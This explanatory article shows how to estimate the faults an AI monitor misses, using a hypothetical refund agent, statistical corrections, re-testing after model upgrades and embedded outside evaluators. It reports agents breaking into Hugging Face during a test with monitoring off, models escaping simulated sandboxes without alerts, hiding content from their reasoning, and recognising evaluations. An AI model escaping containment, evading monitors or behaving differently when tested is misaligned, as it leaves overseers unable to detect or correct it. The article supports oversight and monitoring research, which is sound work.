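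OpenAI described the actions that its new safeguards missed as minor. One was a command that would have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran and did no harm. A tester should record what an action would have done as well as what it did. For example, if the refund agent tries to pay $4,000 for a kettle and the bank rejects the payment, the tester should still record a $4,000 mistake.

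In the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, the monitor hadn't been running. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that it had switched off some safeguards for the cybersecurity test so that the results would reflect what the models could really do. It also concludes in the report that the safeguards it uses in production would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. In a passage that Henry quotes, OpenAI states that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

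Henry heard the physicist Barak Shoshany cite the incident as proof that containment and monitoring don't work. Henry replies that monitoring can't have failed, because nobody had switched it on. OpenAI's result supports Henry on this point, since the agents' reasoning apparently contained enough evidence for a monitor to find. A day's warning would also have given staff time to act.

The result is weaker evidence about how the monitor would do on the next incident. When OpenAI made the claim, its staff already knew what the agents had done, and a monitor may do better on an incident its designers have studied than on one they have never seen. A fair replay would use a version of the monitor finished before the staff learned of the incident. OpenAI would also have to run that version on ordinary days, because a warning that comes a day early is useful only if the security team doesn't also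 receive a hundred false alarms.

A monitor misses incidents wherever it isn't running. If monitors cover 80% of the places where agents work and catch 79.6% of the incidents there, they catch about 64% of all incidents, assuming that incidents are equally common everywhere. During the break-in, the agents were working where the monitor didn't cover them. The shop should therefore plant some of its test faults in every system its agent can use, including test environments where someone may have turned the monitor off.

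## Estimating what the monitor misses in live traffic

A test on known faults covers only the faults the shop has collected. Customers, products and the agent's mistakes all change, so the shop also needs to estimate how many faults its monitor misses in current traffic.

Alerts alone can't show how many faults the monitor misses. Reviewers find 135 faults among a day's 1,133 alerts, but the monitor would catch that many whether the agent made 150 faults and the monitor missed 10% of them, or the agent made 1,350 and the monitor missed 90%. A drop in catches is also ambiguous, because the agent may be making fewer faults or more of the kind the monitor can't detect.

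Four methods add the missing information from somewhere else:

| Method | What the shop adds to its alerts | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | A check of some runs that the monitor passed | The reviewer doesn't overlook the same faults as the monitor |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | The monitor's error rates from a test | The same rates hold for today's faults |
| Capture and recapture | Another list of faults, such as complaints | Being on one list doesn't make a fault more or less likely to be on the other |
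| Prediction-powered inference | Many labels from a model and a few from people | People labelled a random sample, and labelled it correctly |

### Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs

The most direct method is to check some of the 98,867 runs that the monitor passed. A computer should pick them at random, because a reviewer who looks for interesting cases will find more faults than a typical sample contains. If the shop reviews a share ψ of the unflagged runs and finds x faults, the estimates are:

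missed faults = x / ψ

all faults = faults the monitor caught + x / ψ

Epidemiologists use the same formula when they add a random sample to an existing disease register, as *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) describes.

A 5% sample is 4,943 runs, which should contain about three of the 65 missed faults. If reviewers find three, the shop estimates 3 / 0.05 = 60 missed faults. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175 missed faults, which corresponds to a miss rate of 8% to 56%.

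At five minutes per run, this review takes 412 hours, or a day's work for about fifty people. The shop could instead review 250 runs a day for 20 days, which takes about three people and gives a similarly precise estimate of the daily average. For a much more precise estimate, within 20% of the true number, reviewers would have to find about 96 missed faults. That means reading some 146,000 runs, which would take one person about six years.

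Sometimes the reviewers find nothing. If a share r of the unflagged runs is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in n random runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after a review of n runs with no faults, the shop can say with 95% confidence that r is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 4,943 runs it gives:

3 / 4,943 × 98,867 ≈ 60 missed faults at most

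If there are 65 missed faults, a reviewer who makes no mistakes has only about a 4% chance of finding none in the sample. But if the reviewer is another copy of the monitor's model, with the same records and the same blind spots, it finds none every day, and the shop reports at most 60 missed faults although there are 65. After 30 days the sample has grown to 148,290 runs, and the same formula gives at most two missed faults a day. The confidence level accounts only for chance in which runs are sampled, so a larger sample makes the wrong estimate look more certain.

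OpenAI sends a model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its monitors don't flag. The volume is a good reason to use a model, because OpenAI's earlier monitor read tens of millions of sessions, and 5% of that is at least 500,000. Any failure that the reviewer finds and a person confirms is one that the monitors missed and OpenAI would otherwise not know about. When the reviewer finds no failures, the value of that result depends on how much the reviewer differs from the monitors, for example in its training, the records it can open or the time it spends on each case.

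The refund shop can see the effect of this choice by using the models it compared earlier. The table assumes that a person confirms every fault the reviewer reports:

| Reviewer of the 5% sample | Missed faults found per day, on average | Estimate of missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| A person who makes no mistakes | 3.25 | 65 |
| Another developer's model | 1.45 | 29 |
| A sibling of the agent's model | 0.65 | 13 |
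| The monitor's own model, with the same blind spots | 0 | 0 |

Confirming the outside model's flags matters because it would also flag about 40 clean runs in the sample. Counting those runs as missed faults would raise the estimate from 29 to more than 800.

The shop can correct the outside model's estimate of 29 by dividing it by the model's catch rate on the faults the monitor missed. The model catches 29 of those 65 faults, or 45%, so the corrected estimate is 65. Using its 55% catch rate on all faults gives 29 / 0.55 ≈ 53, which is still too low because the faults the monitor missed are harder to catch. The shop can measure the 45% rate only on misses that someone found without either model.

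### Using reversed payments and other outside signals

Only about one in 1,500 unflagged runs is faulty, so almost every run in a random sample will be clean. To find where faults are more common, the shop could look for outside signals, such as payments that the bank reversed, customers who wrote again within a week, and orders whose stock count no longer matches.

OpenAI describes a related approach on its alignment blog. Reasoning models read real conversations and look for subtle signs in users' reactions that the assistant failed them, even when the users didn't notice the problem.

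Suppose 2,000 of the shop's unflagged runs carry such a signal and contain 40 of the 65 missed faults. The other 96,867 runs contain 25. If the shop can afford 2,000 reviews, it can divide them in several ways:

| Reviews of runs with a signal | Reviews of other runs | Missed faults found, on average | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (about 40) | About 1,960 | 1.3 | 56 |
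| 300 | 1,700 | 6.4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.3 | 49 |

The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated number of missed faults. To get the right total, the shop must divide the faults found in each group by that group's own sampling rate:

missed faults = x₁ / ψ₁ + x₂ / ψ₂

If the shop reviews 1,000 runs from each group, it samples 50% of the runs with a signal and about 1% of the others. Each fault found in the first group therefore counts as two, and each fault found in the second counts as 97. Without these weights, the shop would estimate from 20 faults in 2,000 reviews that 1% of all unflagged runs are faulty, or about 1,000 missed faults.

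The best way to divide the reviews depends on their purpose. Reviewing mostly runs with a signal finds the most examples, which the shop can use to improve the monitor. To estimate the total, most reviews should go to the other runs, because a few rare faults there create most of the uncertainty.

A model can help choose the runs without biasing the result. If it misreads a customer's reaction, the run moves to the group with the lower sampling rate, but it can still be picked, and its weight corrects for the lower rate. This no longer works if the shop reviews only runs with a signal. The estimate would then miss most overpayments, because customers rarely report them.

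### Keeping human reviewers blind

A human reviewer can repeat the monitor's mistake too. If the screen shows "Passed: request made within 30 days" above the lamp order, the reviewer may accept the date count without checking it. Suppose seeing the verdict makes reviewers overlook 40% of the faults the monitor missed. They would find about two faults in the 5% sample instead of three, and the estimate would average 39 missed faults instead of 65.

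The formula for random review depends on preventing this. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity* (2022) sets the corresponding conditions for disease testing in a closed population. People must learn that they are in the random sample only after the day's voluntary testing has closed, so that neither process influences the other, and the test must identify cases without error.

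The shop should mix flagged runs into the review queue, because reviewers who see only unflagged runs will soon realise that the monitor passed all of them, even if its verdicts are hidden. The shop should also remove the monitor's scores and explanations, and hide the agent's closing note at first. The reviewer reads the order, the customer's messages and the refund policy, writes down what the shop owed, and only then sees what the agent paid.

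Reviewing is harder because the faults the monitor misses are rare. A reviewer who reads 96 unflagged runs a day will come across one about once every 16 working days, and few people stay alert for that long. Mixing known faults into the queue helps keep reviewers alert and lets the team measure how many faults they catch. If they catch 80% of the known faults, the team can divide its estimate of missed faults by 0.8, provided the known faults are as hard to spot as the real ones.

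Reviewers' false alarms matter even more. If reviewers wrongly marked one clean run in 1,000 as faulty, the 5% sample would contain about five such errors, more than the number of real faults in it. The estimate would rise from 65 to about 164. A second person should therefore check every reported fault without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

### Correcting the alert count for known error rates

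The shop could calculate the number of faults without reading unflagged runs, using the monitor's alert rate and its error rates from a test. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test.

Let θ be the share of runs that are faulty, t the share of faults the monitor flags, and f its false-alarm rate. The share of all runs it flags is then:

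p = θt + (1 − θ)f

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, in the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses for failure rates:

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

The shop's monitor flags 1.133% of runs and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the shop uses the 10% miss rate from its first test, t is 0.9:

θ = (0.01133 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) ≈ 0.00149

That is about 149 faults a day, of which the monitor would have missed about 15. With the true catch rate of 67.5%, the formula gives 0.00133 / 0.665 = 0.002, or the correct 200 faults a day. The formula depends on the catch rate the shop puts in, so an error in that rate produces an error in the estimated number of faults.

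The estimate is also very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, because most alerts are false. If the shop measured that rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate would rise from 200 to 350 faults. At 1.1%, it would fall to about 50.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this uncertainty. In the shop's terms, with n runs in live traffic, m₀ known clean runs and m₁ known faults, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

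[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

With 100,000 live runs, 10,000 known clean runs and 200 known faults, the estimate is 200 faults, with a 95% interval of about 310 either side. Since the number of faults can't be negative, the interval runs from 0 to about 510. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate.

The shop can avoid this problem because people already review its alerts. It knows that 135 were real, so it can ignore the false alarms and divide 135 by the catch rate of 0.675, which gives an estimate of 200 faults. If it measured the catch rate on 200 of the agent's own faults, the interval around that estimate is about 182 to 221. The full formula is more useful to a company that can't check all its alerts.

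Lee and colleagues address a different use, in which a language model judges another model's answers and researchers report the share it accepts. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones will overstate the other model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understate it when the true figure is above 75%. Lee and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's error rates on answers that people have marked. They also suggest starting with a small pilot, then collecting more right answers or more wrong ones, whichever would reduce the uncertainty more.

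*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgements of whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 87% of the similar pairs and 97% of the dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, and lists as a limitation that this assumes the same rates for all of them.

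That assumption often fails when the answers come from different models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by t − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The formula divides by J, so when J is low, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large error in the estimate. In one comparison on these questions, using the same error rates for both models made the less accurate model look clearly better.

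For the shop, the correction works only if a fault is as likely to be flagged today as it was in the test. A rise in the number of faults alone doesn't invalidate it, but if the extra faults are lamp refunds, the monitor catches a smaller share of all faults and the catch rate from the test no longer applies.

### Comparing the monitor's catches with complaints

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and tagging some animals, releasing them, and counting the tagged animals in a second catch. If a quarter of the animals in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that epidemiologists adopted the method because they often don't know what share of cases their surveillance systems detect. Software engineers have also used it. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is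 Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues first estimated the number of defects left after an inspection by treating each inspector's findings as one catch.

The shop has one list of 135 faults from its monitor. Suppose customer complaints reveal 40 faults, and 27 of these are also on the monitor's list. The monitor caught 27 / 40 = 67.5% of the faults in the complaints. If that is also its catch rate for all faults, the total is:

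135 × 40 / 27 = 200

This is correct only if complaints and alerts are independent. Customers notice obviously wrong refunds, and the monitor flags them too. If 36 of the 40 faults are on both lists for this reason, the estimate falls to 150.

The lists can also overlap too little. When an alert leads staff to correct a refund before the customer notices, the customer never complains. If the overlap fell to 18, the estimate would be 300.

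*Hepatitis A surveillance* gives Chapman's version of the formula, which reduces bias in small samples. With lists of L₁ and L₂ faults and an overlap of a, it is:

N = (L₁ + 1)(L₂ + 1) / (a + 1) − 1

95% interval = N ± 1.96 × √[(L₁ + 1)(L₂ + 1)(L₁ − a)(L₂ − a) / ((a + 1)²(a + 2))]

The table shows what this interval would be for each overlap:

| Faults on both lists | Simple estimate | 95% interval (Chapman) |
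|---|---|---|
| 18 | 300 | 205–380 |
| 27 | 200 | 162–235 |
| 36 | 150 | 137–162 |

Two of the three intervals exclude the true number, and the one based on too much overlap is the narrowest. A team that saw only its own result could not tell whether its interval was wrong.

The data from two lists can't show whether the lists are independent. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example of one source influencing another. If the police and the labour inspectorate know of a death at work, the doctor who fills in the death certificate has probably heard about it too. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence between two requires a third. Even three lists don't help if all three miss the same subtle faults.

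*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested the method on AI agents' logs in an experiment where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while the two relays that carried the telemetry went down together for 15 to 45 seconds. Each run contained 316 to 353 actions, and on average about 7% were missing from every log.

When Theodoro compared the telemetry with a record of the system's final state, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical reasons, mostly late calls. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 90%.

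When Theodoro used only the two telemetry logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was too low by 54 actions on average. Both logs had lost records in the same outage, so their agreement revealed little about what was missing from both. An estimate based on a monitor and a complaints list has the same weakness if both pick up obvious faults.

An earlier simulation in the same paper is even closer to the shop's problem. Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell to 19%, while the intervals barely widened.

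The shop can make the lists independent by drawing one of them at random. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) calls such a list an anchor stream, and shows that the other list then doesn't have to be representative at all. In a random sample of 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 runs, people would find about 10 faults, and the monitor would have caught 67.5% of them on average, however obvious or subtle they were. This is the same as random review, except that the sample also includes flagged runs, which the shop's reviewers read anyway.

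Complaints still give a minimum for the total number of faults. With an overlap of 27, the two lists contain 135 + 40 − 27 = 148 different faults, so any estimate below 148 is wrong. Complaints can also help reviewers choose which unflagged runs to check.

### Combining many model labels with a few human ones

A model can label every unflagged run, but it makes mistakes. People make fewer mistakes but can label only a sample. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels to correct the model's. For the share of unflagged runs that are faulty, the estimate is:

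human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in all runs − model's rate in the sample)

If the model happens to flag a larger share of the sample than of all traffic, the sample probably contains too many faults as well, so the second term lowers the estimate. The number λ sets the size of this adjustment. It is 1 in the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that makes the estimate least uncertain.

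Suppose the outside model reads all 98,867 runs that the monitor did not flag, and flags 827 of them, of which 29 are real faults. People label a random 5% of the 98,867 runs without seeing the model's verdicts, and find three faults. The human labels alone give an estimate of 60 missed faults. The model flagged 45 runs in the sample, which scales up to 900 across all 98,867 runs, 73 more than it actually flagged. Setting λ = 1 subtracts this whole excess from the human estimate and gives 60 − 73 = −13 missed faults, which is impossible.

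The model's labels are too noisy for a λ of 1, since only one in 29 of its alarms is real. At that setting, the estimate's typical error would be about 126 faults, compared with 35 from the human labels alone. PPI++ would set λ to about 0.035, which gives an estimate of 57 faults with a typical error of just under 35. The method remains correct on average however inaccurate the model's labels are, but here they barely improve the estimate.

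It helps much more with common problems. Suppose the shop wants to know how many replies fail to mention when the money will arrive. If 30% leave this out, and the model labels each kind of reply correctly 95% of the time, 1,000 human labels combined with the model's labels are about as informative as more than 4,000 human labels alone.

The model also has to agree with people often enough. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper therefore trains a classifier to find the comparisons where the model is likely to agree with people.

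When faults are rare, the model's alarms are more useful for choosing which runs people review. With the same 4,943 reviews, people could read all 827 runs that the outside model flagged and a random 4,116 of the rest. They would find about 30 missed faults instead of three, and the typical error would fall from 35 to 29.

Researchers disagree about which correction is safer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that prediction-powered estimates were less uncertain than Rogan–Gladen estimates for yes-or-no labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human labels come from different data, such as last month's traffic. But their argument holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler found that these rates can vary greatly between models.

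Prediction-powered inference has an advantage in live traffic because the shop can meet its main condition by drawing a new random sample for people to label, while it can't keep the monitor's error rates constant. The shop does need to fix the sampling rules in advance. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, most work on evaluating AI this way assumes that earlier labels don't influence which cases people label next. If reviewers find a bad lamp refund and then search for more, the shop should keep the extra cases out of the estimate and add them to its collection of known faults.

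## Re-testing after changes and letting outsiders check

A miss rate applies to one version of the agent, one version of the monitor and one set of records. If any of these changes, the figure still on the dashboard may be wrong. AI developers have the same problem. Jordan Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that much of today's oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode. In a summary of the report, Taylor writes that developers should forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".

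### What a new model does to an old test

Suppose the shop's supplier releases a better model, and the shop moves both the agent and the monitor to it on the same day. The new agent makes 120 faults a day instead of 200. To see what has changed, the shop runs the old and new monitors on faults from both agents:

| | Old agent's 200 faults | New agent's 120 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor misses | 65 (32.5%) | 42 (35%) |
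| New monitor misses | 40 (20%) | 54 (45%) |

A team that tested only on its collection of old faults would report that the miss rate had fallen from 32.5% to 20%. In production it has risen to 45%, because the monitor now runs on the new model, which misjudges many of the cases the new agent gets wrong. The shop still misses fewer faults than before, 54 a day instead of 65, but with the old monitor it would miss only 42. If both monitors miss the same 30 faults, running them side by side would reduce the misses to 30 a day.

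To fill in the right-hand column, the shop can give the new agent the 4,000 past requests the accountant has already decided, since the right outcomes don't depend on the model. Apollo Research recommends testing monitors on this kind of data, drawn from sources a team can easily refresh as the agents change.

A better agent makes this test less precise because it produces fewer faults. Five runs of each request gave about 120 faults with the old agent but would give only about 72 with the new one. Of those 72, the new monitor would miss about 14 that the old monitor catches, and the old monitor would miss about 7 that the new one catches. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the shop should add more requests before it decides which monitor to keep.

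A monitor's miss rate can also rise when nobody has changed the monitor. Suppose the shop corrects the agent's instructions after every alert, until the 135 faults a day that the monitor catches no longer occur. The monitor misses all 65 that remain, so its miss rate is now 100%, even though the shop has fewer faults than before.

### When to re-test

| Event | What may have changed | What to run again |
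|---|---|---|
| New agent model or instructions | The kinds of mistake the agent makes | The 4,000 decided requests |
| New monitor model or instructions | The overlap with the agent's mistakes, and the meaning of a score | Old faults, new faults and ordinary clean runs |
| New refund policy or product | The right outcomes | The affected requests, after the accountant has decided them again |
| New log format, summariser or sampling rule | The evidence that reaches the monitor | Planted events, with a search after every stage |
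| New tool or system for the agent | The share of the agent's work that a monitor reads | Planted faults in the new system |
| Changes to servers or software that run the models | The behaviour of a model whose name is the same | A fixed set of runs, sent through the production servers |
| Unexplained change in alerts or complaints | Unknown | A random review of unflagged runs |

A new tool is easy to overlook. If the shop lets the agent pay refunds as gift cards, and the gift-card system keeps its own log, a monitor that reads only the payment log will miss those refunds. The number of alerts then falls, so the agent appears to have improved.

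Classifiers that read the agent's activations need to be re-tested with every new version of the agent, because they were trained on the old version's activations. Taylor wants researchers to measure whether a model's internal concepts shift during further training, and whether that makes these classifiers harder to build afterwards.

Between full tests, the shop can compare the new monitor with the old one. Suppose the old monitor flags 1,133 runs a day, the new one flags 1,100, and 500 of these are the same runs. The two disagree on 633 + 600 = 1,233 runs, or about 1.2% of traffic. The shop records this figure for a few weeks to learn how much it normally varies. If it jumps to 1,600 on the day of a software update, a person should read a sample of the new disagreements to find out which monitor is wrong. A steady figure doesn't rule out a shared blind spot, because if both monitors miss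 the lamp refunds, they won't disagree about them.

### A decline that routine evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Users noticed the problem before the company's evaluations detected it. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer texts. Starting on 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of users of Anthropic's coding agent had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

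A second bug, from 25 August, put stray Thai or Chinese characters into some English replies and obvious errors into code. The third came from new code for choosing the model's next word. Anthropic's engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. That bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were switched on.

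Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay in finding the bugs. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and it had relied too much on evaluations with noisy results. The bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month.

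None of these reasons involves an AI monitor, so the case is not an example of a shared blind spot, but it shows how an average can hide a problem in a small share of traffic. If the misrouted 0.8% of requests failed 20 percentage points more often than the rest, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points. A 90% score on a 1,000-question test typically varies by about 0.95 points by chance. The test would need about 140,000 questions for the fall to be twice the typical chance variation.

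An agent and a monitor that run on the same servers could also get worse at the same time. The shop can check for this by sending a fixed set of known faults through the production servers every day and counting how many the monitor catches. Anthropic likewise decided to run its quality evaluations continuously on production systems. It also asked users to keep reporting problems, which gives it evidence that doesn't depend on its own tests.

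### Properties that weaken from one model to the next

New models also gradually make some monitoring methods less reliable. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main measurements.

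Monitors that read an agent's reasoning depend on the agent having to write it down. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models UK AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated that the limit was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The same project had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

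This matters for ordinary mistakes as well as deception. If the refund agent counts the days from delivery without writing the count down, the monitor can't check that step, only the result.

UK AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can do, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without triggering an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, identified only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32%. The Mythos 5.2 version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off, but it still refused the task in 64% of runs. The 45% figure excludes those refusals, so about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 45%) ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

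Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网, UK AISI has no figures on how often models do this in real use but still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

A re-test can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it recognises a test. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figure as 43%, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The two figures are not comparable, because Anthropic counts only cases in which the model's internal activations link the suspicion to a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little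 or no estimate of how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether a monitor's result on planted faults is too high or too low.

Upgrading to a new model can weaken several monitoring methods at once, so a team that monitors both actions and reasoning may find that both monitors get worse. In May 2026, Taylor called on researchers to study which monitoring methods are likely to fail together or degrade for the same reasons, but presented this as a personal view, not UK AISI's. *Loss of Oversight* makes the narrower recommendation that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training and use them as an independent check, choosing sources that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those they train on.

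### What outsiders would learn from published figures

A developer may do all of this testing and still leave its customers unable to judge the result. GovAI made five recommendations to companies that monitor their own agents after the fact:

| Recommendation | What it would reveal about shared failures |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs under monitoring, for each type of deployment | Where no monitor runs, but not what the monitors miss elsewhere |
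| Report the share of constructed attacks that reach human review | The combined misses of the monitor and later filters |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Whether people dismiss faults that the monitor caught |
| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Whether detection came soon enough to limit the damage |
| Make the constructed attacks resemble real ones | Whether the other figures apply to faults the agent would really commit |

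These figures would expose a monitor that is weak overall. But a company could publish all of them without revealing that its monitor runs on the same model as the agent, or that this model also wrote the attacks. It would help if the company also published the monitor's miss rates on faults by its own model and on equally difficult faults by other models, and the number of faults that both monitors in each pair miss.

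Companies publish much less than this. GovAI judged that outsiders could not assess Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring from what the companies had reported. OpenAI has since published its results on recorded incidents. Redwood Research (2026), a safety research organisation, asks companies for regular, externally verified reports on whether their models' designs allow reasoning or communication that people can't read. Customers could use these reports to tell when a monitor that depends on written reasoning needs a new test.

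### Evaluators inside the company

An outside tester who receives only the finished model can't check how the developer uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. It therefore proposes embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside the company and try to confirm or disprove the company's safety claims.

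For monitoring, monika_j and Hobbhahn propose six such claims. The first three are that the monitors have coverage, are capable, and are trusted. Capability here means the ability to detect a rogue internal deployment, which is a model running inside the company but outside its developer's control. An evaluator could test coverage by comparing a list of all running agents with the monitors' logs, and capability by planting faults that the company's models did not help write. Using the same model for the agent and the monitor threatens the claim of trust most directly, because whatever makes the agent unreliable may also affect the monitor.

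OpenAI has started a limited version of this. In November 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). One of them, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. METR will have the monitoring records for that run, so it could count the faults that several monitors all missed. If it searches with AI models, the count will depend on how much those models differ from OpenAI's monitors.

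*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Among other questions, they will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its developer's controls. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the published findings, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal limits its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

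Companies have good reasons to limit outsiders' access. Each additional person with access to unreleased models and source code could leak them, and traces can contain customers' addresses or employees' messages. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working inside the company allows assessors to do deeper checks under stronger security controls. Publishing a detailed list of the faults a monitor misses would help anyone who wants to evade it, and future models might learn from the list in their training data. A company can publish the miss rates and keep the cases secret, but readers then have to trust the assessor that the cases were realistic.

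Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even when evaluators have access, their work may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Results can also go out of date, since a developer could replace both its agent and its monitor soon after a four-month assessment ends. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Each report should name the versions of the agent and monitor tested, so that readers can tell when the result no longer applies.
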